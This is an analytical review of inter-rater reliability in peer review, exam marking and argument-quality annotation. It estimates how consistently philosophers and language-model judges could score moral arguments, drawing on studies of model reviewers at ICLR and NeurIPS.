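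Referees sometimes have a professional interest in a paper, such as when it attacks their own work. People who grade anonymous arguments for a study usually have nothing to gain, which should raise agreement a little. But they may care a great deal about the conclusion, which should lower agreement on a panel with mixed views and raise it on a like-minded one. Even strong convictions don't have to determine the score, though. In one case that Cooper and colleagues describe, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

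Finally, the arguments may vary more in quality than the papers that editors send to referees, which would raise reliability. The advantage disappears if all the arguments come from a few good language models and are equally polished.

Overall, argument graders have an advantage over referees, mainly because a researcher can choose their criteria, training, time limit and texts. The peer review range of 0.2 to 0.4 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as a baseline for a well-designed grading study.

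### School essays and exams

In several respects, essay marking is closer than refereeing to grading a moral argument. Markers usually grade many answers to the same question, by students of very different ability, with a mark scheme to follow. Lee's figures of about 0.6 for essay marking and 0.2 for inkblot tests are rough, typical values from a 2009 book by John Rust and Susan Golombok. But the difference between 0.6 and the referees' 0.3 is large in practice, since two essay markers would reach a panel reliability of 0.75, which would take seven referees.

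Two annotators agreed even more closely in *A School Student Essay Corpus* (2024), where they scored several aspects of the quality of school students' argumentative essays. Their agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can also handle ordered scores and more than two graders. They agreed most about content and style, and slightly less about relevance and structure.

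The largest body of evidence comes from England's school exams. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017 for Ofqual, the exams regulator. The exam boards check their examiners by mixing in answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one in twenty. The examiner does not know which answers these are. If a mark is too far from the senior examiners' "definitive" mark, the board can retrain the examiner or stop them marking.

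Even with this supervision, the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade varied by subject, from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one English language and literature qualification. An earlier Ofqual study found an average probability of just over 50% for English literature, about 85% for physics and about 95% for French, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*.

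History and religious studies are the closest subjects to moral philosophy, and religious studies at A level (the exams that students take at 18) usually includes some philosophy and ethics. In history, the median probability of a grade within one of the definitive grade was between 0.96 and 0.99. Rhead and colleagues singled out six subjects for medians in this range. Religious studies was not one of them, and nearly all subjects outside the six had medians at or very close to 1.

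They also looked at six-mark questions in seven subjects, including both of these. Examiners matched the definitive mark exactly about as often as markers in studies from other countries, who did so 46% to 75% of the time. *Summer Series Symposium*, a set of slides on exam marking, reports that examiners matched the definitive mark on 49.5% of 39,091 marked geography items and came within one mark on 87%.

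A grade can be much more reliable than peer review even if it has only a 52% chance of matching the definitive grade. If marking errors follow a bell curve, a 52% chance implies that they have a standard deviation of a little under two thirds of a grade. If candidates' grades have a standard deviation of one and a half grades, the reliability of the total mark is then about 0.8. Under the same assumptions, about 97% of candidates would be within one grade of their definitive grade, which fits Ofqual's finding that more than 95% were in every qualification.

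That 0.8 is closer to the reliability of a panel than of a single rater, because different examiners usually mark different questions in the same exam and their errors partly cancel out.

Unlike moral philosophy, exam boards also have an authority whose mark counts as correct. Rhead and colleagues accept that more than one mark may be legitimate for an answer, but the boards' systems record only the definitive one. If a board appointed Ruth as senior examiner, Paul could learn to mark Singer's argument as she does. Their agreement would rise whether or not she is right about the principle. The geography slides include a related warning that the data do not separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion.

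### People who grade arguments for research

Researchers in computational argumentation, who write programs that find and assess arguments, need people to grade arguments first. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets on the quality of arguments. Agreement between graders was generally moderate, and the datasets' creators commonly attributed this to the task's subjectivity. Few of the graders were experts. Thirteen datasets relied only on directly recruited experts, while 27 relied only on crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay.

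One of the most useful expert datasets is Dagstuhl-15512, a collection of 304 arguments from debate websites. Three researchers in the field scored each argument from 1 to 3 on overall quality and on 14 more specific criteria, such as whether its premises give enough support to its conclusion. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* later used a similar scheme with simplified guidelines. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) asked crowd workers a much vaguer question, whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument in a speech, regardless of their own opinion.

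| Dataset | Texts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl-15512 | Arguments from debate websites | Alpha 0.51 for overall quality (the two experts who agreed most) |
| *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* | Question-and-answer forums | Alpha up to 0.53 |
| *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* | Debate forums | Alpha up to 0.21 |
| *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* | Arguments of a sentence or two | Average kappa 0.12 |

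The 0.51 slightly overstates agreement because it leaves out the third expert. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report all three pairs using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items. The values run from 0.43 to 0.55, so the third expert did not differ much from the other two. In the original scores, agreement on whether premises were sufficient was 0.44, again for the closest pair, while agreement on emotional appeal was only 0.26. This gap is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to grade reasoning and ignore rhetoric.

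Much of the three experts' apparent improvement in agreement could come from having fewer graders and reporting the closest pair, rather than from the guidelines. Before the experts began, seven researchers tried out the scheme on 20 online comments with only brief definitions, and their alpha was no higher than 0.22 for any quality. They then discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. But even in that first trial, the three people who agreed most on a given quality had alphas between 0.23 and 0.60.

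*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a more recent study, supports the same conclusion. Its annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. They all had the same guidelines, but their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches of texts. The variation came mainly from which annotators worked on a batch and had little to do with its content.

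A researcher who keeps only the graders who agree can report a high agreement coefficient without making anyone a better judge. Romberg and colleagues found three datasets whose creators had excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others. They also found that only five datasets recorded the annotators' stance, so it is usually impossible to check whether the graders agreed because they shared a stance.

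Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbots' responses on mental health. Their agreement was low, with a single-rater ICC of 0.269 overall and 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the item closest to ethics. Much of the disagreement was systematic and reflected different clinical approaches. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones.

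### Laypeople grading philosophers

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral reasoning of language models, laypeople and professional philosophers. The philosophers wrote answers, but all the graders were laypeople recruited online, with 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second.

The first experiment used 12 moral scenarios from earlier research, with answers by six language models and by laypeople. The second used 12 new scenarios, designed to make readers pick out the morally relevant details from irrelevant ones, and added answers by philosophers. Graders saw two answers to the same scenario and chose the better one on each of five dimensions:

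- identifying the morally relevant features
- weighing their importance
- explaining why they matter
- combining the reasons into a clear conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

On average, 72.4% of graders chose the more popular answer in the first experiment and 73.4% in the second. Kilov and colleagues describe this as good consistency, but there is always a more popular answer, even when people choose at random. With about 12 graders per comparison in the first experiment and 9 in the second, random choices would produce averages of about 61% and 64%.

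The reported averages and standard deviations imply that two graders would make the same choice about 61% of the time in both experiments, compared with 50% by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.2, close to the 0.17 for journal referees. If scores followed a bell curve, graders with a single-rater reliability of about a third would agree this often. These laypeople therefore agreed about as well as peer reviewers do, even without a detailed rubric.

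The answers may have been unusually hard to tell apart, because Kilov and colleagues had several people answer each scenario and used only the best answer from the laypeople and the best from the philosophers.

The graders rated the philosophers no better than the laypeople on any of the five dimensions. Kilov and colleagues suggest that their laypeople reasoned about as well as professional philosophers on these scenarios, but the lay graders may instead have failed to notice what was better about the philosophers' answers. Having several philosophers grade the same pairs would have made it easier to tell which explanation is right, and knowing how much they agreed with each other would have been useful in itself.

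### Experts grading philosophical critiques

Cooper and colleagues come closest to that. Their dataset has 951 critiques of short philosophical texts on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Six expert raters scored the critiques, although Cooper gave most of the scores. Each critique has an overall score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central its target is to the original argument.

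One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to the first critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what she believes. According to another critique, the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

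To test agreement more systematically, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. Their first scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 from the group's final average, on a measure that combines the overall score with the separate scores. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Afterwards, the average distances had fallen to between 0.06 and 0.07.

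The large initial disagreements mostly came from reading a text differently or from expecting different amounts of detail in a successful critique. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about how to interpret a text, another about how compelling a thought experiment was, and the third about whether the original argument had already taken the objection into account.

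Cooper and colleagues do not give an ICC, but we can estimate it roughly from their other figures. When two critiques of the same text got different overall scores, the average gap was about 0.35, calculated by doubling the error that random scoring would make (0.173). When two raters scored the same critique, their scores differed by about 0.14 to 0.16 on the combined measure. If the two raters' overall scores differed by about as much and followed a bell curve, single-rater reliability was about 0.8. If they differed by 0.2 instead, it was about two thirds.

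Both figures are far higher than any in peer review, but much of the difference comes from how widely the texts vary in quality. The critiques range from simple blunders to near refutations, while the grant applications in the Norwegian study were of fairly similar quality. If the critiques had varied only as much as those applications, relative to the length of the scale, the same raters' reliability would have been between about 0.2 and 0.35.

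The raters also had advantages that a panel of strangers would lack. Four of them co-wrote the paper, so they were using their own rubric. All the raters were grading critiques of a text in front of them, which gave them a shared context that a free-standing moral argument might not provide. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### How little evidence there is

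Research on the moral competence of language models has mostly not filled this gap. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and only 33 asked the models to justify them. MoReBench uses two experts per rubric, but the second edits the first one's work, so there are no independent judgements to compare.

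No one appears to have published a reliability coefficient for professional philosophers independently scoring the same moral arguments. In the closest substitutes, single-grader reliability is about a third for laypeople without a detailed rubric, around 0.5 for argumentation researchers, and perhaps 0.65 to 0.85 for Cooper and colleagues' raters. Philosophers grading a varied set of arguments with a good rubric could plausibly reach 0.5 or more. If the arguments were uniformly competent and the philosophers were told only to judge the reasoning, 0.2 to 0.4 is a more realistic guess.

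## How reliable could expert scoring become?

To get more reliable scores than one philosopher can give, researchers can recruit more graders, split the grade into criteria, train the graders, have the same people grade every text, or let graders discuss their scores. Recruiting more graders is the most dependable option, but usually the most expensive.

### More graders

Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of graders that a panel needs. If r is the single-rater reliability and R is the target,

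number of graders = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

To reach a reliability of 0.75, a panel needs six graders if each is as reliable as the average journal referee (0.34), and twelve if each has a reliability of 0.20, as some grant reviewers do.

| Single-rater reliability | Graders for 0.75 | Graders for 0.90 | Hours to grade 200 arguments to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 | 36 | 400 |
| 0.34 | 6 | 18 | 200 |
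| 0.50 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 5 | 67 |

The hours assume ten minutes per grade, about the middle of the range for Cooper and colleagues' typical ratings. Making individual graders more reliable therefore saves a lot of expert time.

Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the four Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, and consider this far beyond what most funders could manage. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of the four, Foundation Dam, paid 220 kroner per review in 2017 and 2018. The foundation could have afforded twelve reviews of every proposal, which would have cost about 11,000 kroner per funded project, less than 2% of the average grant. But it used three first-round reviewers per proposal, and each already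 reviewed about 70 proposals a year, so it would have needed four times as many reviewers.

At a panel reliability of 0.75, chance still has a large effect on which arguments rank highest. If scores follow a bell curve and two such panels each pick the best tenth of the arguments, only about half of their choices will match. At a reliability of 0.90, about 70% will match. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, reports that a second run of one funding competition would very probably have produced different winners.

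All these calculations assume that graders' errors are independent. In the first section's example, the variance between arguments was 3 and each grader's error variance was 7, so the average of seven graders had a reliability of 0.75. Suppose all seven work in one department, and 1 point of each grader's error variance comes from a taste they share, such as a fondness for thought experiments. Averaging reduces the other 6 points to 6/7 but leaves the shared point unchanged. Measured against philosophers in general, the panel's reliability is 3/(3 + 1 + 0.86), or 0.62. Adding more graders from the same department could not raise it above 0.75.

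The ICC cannot detect a shared taste, so the problem would not show up in the department's own data, which would give a panel reliability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 0.86), or 0.82. A panel of seven philosophers with no tastes in common would produce better scores, even though its calculated reliability would be lower, at 0.75.

### Separate criteria

Asking reviewers to score qualities such as originality, significance, clarity and design separately has not improved agreement much. The single-rater reliabilities in Lee's list range only from 0.12 to 0.28.

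One reason may be that reviewers form an overall opinion and let it shape their score on every criterion. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found this pattern in 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme that funds researchers' training and mobility. Three raters separately scored each proposal on four or five criteria, such as scientific quality and impact. Different raters' scores for the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37, while one rater's scores for different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74. One rater's score for impact predicted a second rater's score for training almost as well as it predicted the second rater's score for impact.

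Reviewers can score criteria separately when a flaw is obvious. In the experiment by Schmaling and Gallo, reviewers scored invented proposals on a scale where 1 was best. When a proposal had a risky investigator, the average investigator score worsened from 1.57 to 3.93, while the average score for the research approach changed little, from 2.26 to 2.44. But the proposals were short summaries with a planted weakness, and individual scores still varied widely.

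Reviewers should find it easier to score separate criteria reliably in theoretical physics, because a specialist can often follow the whole paper. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, used public reviews from the journal *SciPost Physics*, whose reviewers can score papers from 1 to 6 on several qualities. For 505 theoretical papers, the single-rater ICC was 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour. These differences are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that reviewers agree more about rigour than about the other two.

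Thelwall and Hołyst examined cases where one reviewer scored a paper's rigour at least two points lower than the other, and found a reason for the difference in 49 reports. The lower-scoring reviewer complained of inadequate explanations in 22 of them and objected to the paper's assumptions in 19, but found incorrect results in only three. Graders of moral arguments can expect to disagree for similar reasons, since they too have to decide whether a premise is acceptable and how much a writer may leave unexplained.

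Adding up the three scores helped a little. The total had an ICC of 0.45, presumably because some of a reviewer's errors on one criterion cancel errors on another. A panel needs five reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75 when the ICC is 0.40, but only four when it is 0.45.

### Narrower questions

Agreement can be much higher when the questions are narrow. Thelwall and Hołyst describe a 1991 study by Oxman and colleagues in which nine judges assessed 36 review articles in the health sciences. The ICC was 0.87 for whether the article reported its search methods and 0.86 for whether it reported its criteria for including studies. It was only 0.40 for whether the data supported the conclusions.

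Whether a paper reports its search methods is mostly a question of fact, while deciding whether its conclusions are justified requires evaluating an argument. A rubric full of factual questions could therefore produce excellent agreement without making judges any better at the harder task of evaluating arguments.

Reviewers can disagree even when they answer the same questions. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered the same questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed 72% of the time about the manuscript's structure and flow, but only 53% about whether the data supported the interpretation. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

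A yes-or-no rubric for the argument about hospital fines might award a point for considering an objection. Ruth and Paul would agree that the writer doesn't earn it. But a writer could earn the point by adding a feeble objection and dismissing it, and the rubric would still not settle how much the gap between "some patients" and "all patients" matters. If the objection must also be serious, the rubric measures more of what matters, but Ruth and Paul can disagree again.

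Narrow questions are worth asking when they test something important, such as whether the conclusion covers more cases than the premises do. Researchers can check whether a rubric omits too much by asking other experts for overall grades and comparing them with the rubric's totals.

### Training

A 2015 study by Sattler and colleagues tested an 11-minute online training video for grant reviewers. Reliability was 0.89 among people who took the training and 0.61 among people who only received written information, according to a 2021 paper by Hesselberg and colleagues. Participants had to match descriptions to the scores they represented, but they did not review any proposals. The study therefore shows that people can quickly learn a scale, which is only part of learning to grade.

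The 2021 paper reports a randomised trial with real proposals at Foundation Dam. About half of the 41 reviewers received reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's, while the rest received only general information about past scores. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 without it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

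Over the same year, the reliability of three reviewers' average score rose from 0.33 to 0.43 across the programme. That implies single-rater reliabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20. The feedback may have helped both groups, but the reviewers also had another year's experience, and the trial had no group without any feedback.

In their 2026 study, Hesselberg and colleagues mention a higher single-rater figure of 0.29 at a Norwegian funder after an intervention to raise agreement. They don't name the funder, and the figure does not match the Foundation Dam trial. Even 0.29 is within the normal range for reviewers without special training.

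The wider evidence is also discouraging. Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and concluded that training may do little or nothing for the quality of peer review. Only the Foundation Dam trial measured the effect of feedback on agreement, and it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Individual feedback could plausibly have done anything from widening the gap by 0.14 points to narrowing it by 0.50 points, about a quarter of its original size.

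None of this tests the training that seems most promising for moral arguments, in which graders score practice texts, compare their reasons and agree on how the rubric applies to hard cases. A grader can learn from feedback about average scores that they are harsher than their colleagues, but not that they have misread the criterion about unstated premises.

Giving graders more time may help slightly. In the 2026 Norwegian data, reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed roughly 6% less than ordinary panel members. If errors shrank by 6%, a single-rater reliability of 0.30 would rise to about 0.33.

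### The same readers for every text

Reviewers who see only one or two papers have to guess what counts as a 5. Some may compare a paper with the best work in the field and others with what the journal usually publishes. Thelwall and Hołyst think these different standards are probably the biggest cause of disagreement. They cite Seeber and colleagues, who found that reviewers with experience of the same funding scheme are more consistent, but that general reviewing experience makes no difference.

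The Australian "reader system" gave reviewers a common standard of comparison by having a small group of senior academics read every proposal in their subdiscipline. Jayasinghe and colleagues found higher reliability than under traditional review, in which thousands of assessors read one or a few proposals each:

| Score | Traditional review, 1996 | Reader system, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Research project | 0.475 | 0.643 |
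| Researcher | 0.572 | 0.881 |

They also found the system faster and cheaper. But the traditional figures cover all disciplines, while the reader trial covered only psychology and education in the following year, so quality may have varied more in one set of proposals than in the other.

These reliabilities are for average ratings, so they also depend on the number of readers. Traditional proposals had an average of 4.3 external reviewers, according to Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond in *Peer review in the funding of research in higher education*. A panel reliability of 0.475 for ratings of the research project therefore implies about 0.17 for a single reviewer. The summary of the trial does not give the number of readers behind the 0.643. If there were four, each had a reliability of about 0.31, a large improvement over 0.17. If there were eight, each had a reliability of about 0.18, and nearly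 all of the gain came from having more readers.

Reading a handful of texts is probably not enough to give reviewers a common standard. Thelwall and Hołyst also analysed 1,008 physics articles from Italy's national research evaluation, where each reviewer probably assessed about five outputs. The ICC for the total score was 0.40, slightly lower than the 0.45 at *SciPost Physics*.

A study of moral arguments can use the same graders throughout without extra resources if they have time to read everything. A harsh grader is then equally harsh to every argument, so severity cannot affect the ranking. However, the same few people's tastes affect every score.

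### Discussion

The three raters of each Marie Curie proposal scored it separately on a scale of 0 to 100, then met in Brussels and agreed on a joint score. Pina and colleagues found that the meetings usually changed little. The joint score correlated at 0.957 with the average of the three original scores, and 61% of proposals moved by less than 2 points. Only 368 proposals, or 1.5%, moved by 10 points or more, and these were about equally likely to go up or down. Even when all three original scores were at least 10 points apart from each other, the correlation was 0.917.

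The meetings may still have been useful, because small changes to scores can help if they go in the right direction. Pina and colleagues report an ICC of 0.67, which must describe the average of three raters, since the correlations between raters imply about 0.40 for a single rater. Starting from 0.67, adjustments of the size they observed could have raised reliability to about 0.90 if every change corrected a mistake. If the changes were unrelated to quality, reliability would have fallen to about 0.61.

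Deciding between these possibilities requires two groups that discuss the same texts separately. If discussion adds information, the two groups' scores should move closer together. At NeurIPS in 2021, the scores hardly moved closer. Pina and colleagues also cite two studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement within the panel without making the final score more reliable.

Discussion can create agreement through social pressure. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* mentions a journalist who watched a panel of the American Cancer Society and described a "cheerleader" effect, in which one or two reviewers changed the others' preferences. If Paul is senior and confident, Ruth may change her grade to match his without learning anything about the argument.

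But discussion is probably more useful for moral arguments than these results suggest, because it can correct oversights like Ruth's failure to notice the slip in Singer's argument. The best arrangement is for graders to score alone, exchange reasons and then score again privately, and for the researchers to keep both sets of scores.

Graders don't need to discuss every text. Pina and colleagues suggest relying mainly on the average of the separate scores and holding meetings only for complex schemes and the roughly 15% of proposals with large disagreements. In a study of 200 arguments, that percentage would mean discussing about 30.

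### Large open panels

In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, the philosophers Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) argue that journals' referees should be replaced by open review, in which authors post papers online and anyone can score them. They reason that if six graders are better than two, sixty should be better still. They expect open review to produce more reviews per paper, partly because when a journal rejects a paper and its authors submit it to another, the old reviews normally don't go with it.

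Arvan and colleagues start from the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows. Arvan and colleagues then prove two similar results for peer review. In the first, reviewers give numerical scores, and averaging reduces their errors as in the Spearman-Brown formula. In the second, reviewers value a paper's features differently, and their individual biases tend to cancel out.

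By the theorem, referees who agree only slightly more often than chance could still be useful together. If half of all papers deserve acceptance and each referee independently reaches the right verdict with probability p, kappa is (2p − 1)². The average kappa of 0.17 for journal referees then corresponds to p = 0.71. A majority of three such referees would be right 79% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of 21 about 98%.

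These results depend on the assumptions that reviewers are competent, share a standard of quality, and make independent errors. Arvan and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts peer review already accepts the first two, because reviews could not identify good papers otherwise. That is a fair reply to defenders of journals, but it does not show that the assumptions are true. Arvan and colleagues leave that question to further research.

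For moral arguments, the most doubtful assumption is that reviewers share a standard. Suppose utilitarians give Singer's argument 8.5 on average and libertarians give it 3.5. In a very large group that is 70% utilitarian and 30% libertarian, the average score will be about 7. With the proportions reversed, it will be about 5. Adding more people with the same mix of views makes each average more precise but doesn't show which is right.

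An open panel may also attract less competent graders. Suppose three philosophers each have an error variance of 7, so their average has an error variance of 2.3. If three lay graders join them whose errors are typically twice as large (a variance of 28), the error variance of the average rises to 2.9. Arvan and colleagues point out that giving better reviewers more weight solves this. The best weights would lower the variance to 1.9, but choosing them requires knowing how accurate each grader is.

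It is hard to keep open reviewers' scores independent, because reviewers can read each other's reviews and groups can organise to push a score up or down. Arvan and colleagues suggest publishing the experts' average score alongside everyone's, and treating a large gap between the mean and the median as a warning. They also cite studies in which researchers predicted whether published experiments would replicate, and markets where forecasters could see each other's bets did at least as well as private surveys. That is encouraging, but replications eventually produce results that show which forecasters were right. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how correlated open reviewers' opinions are.

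Researchers can get most of the benefit of a grading panel open to everyone by recruiting philosophers with different moral views and keeping each one's scores hidden from the others until all the graders have finished.

### An estimate for philosophers

The table below gives estimates for philosophers who have a tested rubric, practice arguments and enough time. No study has measured these reliabilities directly.

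| Arguments | One philosopher | Average of five philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Widely varying quality | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| All reasonably competent | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The upper row starts from the figure of about 0.5 that argumentation researchers achieved and allows for some improvement from a better rubric and practice. It stays below the best estimates for Cooper and colleagues' raters, who had advantages that most panels would lack. The lower row keeps the range for peer reviewers, since neither training nor separate criteria has reliably raised their agreement above it.

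The panel figures are based on a guess that the five philosophers share a tenth of their error variance. If their errors were fully independent, the ranges would be about 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.55 to 0.77. The guess matters most when individual reliability is low. If one philosopher's reliability is 0.2 and a tenth of the error variance is shared, adding more graders can't raise the panel's reliability above 0.71.

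## How do model judges compare with human graders?

Model judges are far cheaper than philosophers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, obtained 900 model reviews of conference papers for about $300, or 33 cents each. At that price a researcher could grade every argument many times, but the scores are useful only if they agree well enough with those of human graders, and studies of that agreement are easy to misread.

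### The highest possible correlation with one human

If single-rater reliability is 0.34, the average for journal referees in the 2010 meta-analysis, two referees' scores for the same papers will correlate at 0.34. A model that gave every paper exactly its panel consensus would be perfect by the panel's standards, but its scores would correlate at only 0.58 with any one referee's, because individual referees make errors. This ceiling is the square root of the single-rater reliability.

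A model that correlates at 0.45 with one referee does better than a second referee would, but falls well short of the ceiling of 0.58. Dividing 0.45 by 0.58 gives the model's correlation with the panel consensus, about 0.77, which is roughly what the average score of three referees would achieve.

| Correlation with one referee | Correlation with the panel consensus | Equivalent to the average of |
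|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.34 | less than one referee |
| 0.34 | 0.58 | one referee |
| 0.45 | 0.77 | about 3 referees |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | about 5 referees |
| 0.55 | 0.94 | about 16 referees |
| 0.58 | 1.00 | an unlimited number |

Small differences near the ceiling matter a lot. An increase from 0.50 to 0.55 is equivalent to adding about ten referees.

The ceiling is higher when researchers compare the model with an average of several people, and it is 0.82 for the average of four referees. A correlation of 0.60 with that average would be good but far from perfect. The same correlation with a single referee would be above the ceiling, most likely by chance or because the model's training data included that referee's scores.

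Even a perfect correlation with the panel consensus would not make a model right, because the model could share the referees' mistakes.

### Why middling scores look good

Some studies measure how close a model's scores are to human scores, instead of whether the two rise and fall together. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did this for 504 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. For each paper they set one human reviewer aside and averaged the others' scores. They then measured how far the model and the set-aside reviewer each were from that average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the distance from 1:

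| Reviewer | Closeness to the other humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.882 |
| Human reviewer | 0.835 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.791 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to beat the human reviewers, but so would a reviewer who gave all 504 papers the same score, the overall human average. That reviewer's closeness would be about 0.87 if each paper has four reviewers, single-rater reliability is about 0.32, and scores follow a bell curve.

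The constant reviewer does well because someone who always gives a 4 or a 5 is seldom far from the other reviewers. A human who gives one paper a 2 and another an 8 will sometimes be far from them, but those scores contain some information about the papers, unlike the constant reviewer's. So the comparison of 0.882 with 0.835 is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges papers better than people do, or even that it can distinguish between papers.

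The same study has better evidence that it can. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the model scores the accepted paper higher 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The constant reviewer would get 50%.

Measuring how close a model's scores are to human scores also penalises harsh grading. GPT-5.5 gave the papers an average of 3.55 out of 10, compared with 4.68 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it could rank the papers just as well and still do worse on this measure. That penalty is appropriate if there is a pass mark, but not if the scores are only used to rank the arguments.

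### GPT-5 as an extra reviewer

*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), a large study of model reviewers, avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, on which a reviewer who gives every paper the same score does badly. Five models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. The researchers calculated alpha for each paper's human reviewers, then recalculated it with a model added to the panel.

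| Panel | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Humans and GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Humans and OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Humans and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The 0.36 measures agreement among four humans and GPT-5, so six of the ten pairs of reviewers behind it are human and only four include GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 raised the overall figure by about 0.02, which implies that its agreement with individual humans was roughly 0.39 at ICLR and 0.30 at NeurIPS. If alpha is treated as a correlation, GPT-5 was then about as good as the average of one and a half to two human reviewers.

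That result is impressive for a single reading of each paper, but there are some reasons to doubt it. Two thirds of the gain at NeurIPS comes from 2022, when the human reviewers agreed least. ICLR's reviews are public, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the older ones in training, and the gain there was smallest for 2024 and 2025. Some of the recent human reviewers probably also used language models, which would inflate a model's agreement with them.

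The other models did worse. DeepSeek-V3 gave so many papers an 8 that adding it to the panel cut agreement by more than half. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on conference reviews, came close to a human reviewer, so training on the right examples can make up for much of the disadvantage of being small.

Żurawicki and colleagues also gave each model two prompts, a short, general one and a detailed one with the conference's own rating labels. GPT-5's scores under the two prompts agreed with an alpha of 0.76 at ICLR and 0.47 at NeurIPS. For every other model, alpha was close to zero or negative, so the prompt affected the scores more than the paper did. A result for a model judge therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested.

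### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez asked whether models' scores match conference decisions. They took 300 papers from ICLR 2026 on similar topics: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks, the highest category. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with the decision removed and web search switched off.

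All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones. The paper's test statistics fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated number. If that was the sample, GPT-5.4 ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 79% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 75% and Gemini 69%. The human reviewers' average score did so 92% of the time.

The human figure is inflated, however, because the conference based its decisions on those same reviews. A fairer comparison would be with new human reviewers. If they agreed with the original ones about as much as reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR usually do, and scores followed a bell curve, one new reviewer would reach about 70% and a new panel of four a little under 80%. The models' results fall in the same range.

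None of the models scored talks significantly higher than posters, while the human averages were clearly higher for talks, with a median of 6.5 against 5.33 for posters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that a model that can separate accepted from rejected papers does not necessarily agree with finer human judgements. That is true, but new human reviewers might not reproduce the distinction between talks and posters either. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two sets of committees mostly chose different papers for special presentation.

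The comparison also sets a single model review against the average of several human reviews. Reviewers had to choose 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and no model ever used 0 or 10. If a model gives most accepted papers a 6, its scores can't be used to rank those papers. An average of four human scores has many more possible values. Averaging several reviews from the same model would be a fairer test, and would cost little at 33 cents a review.

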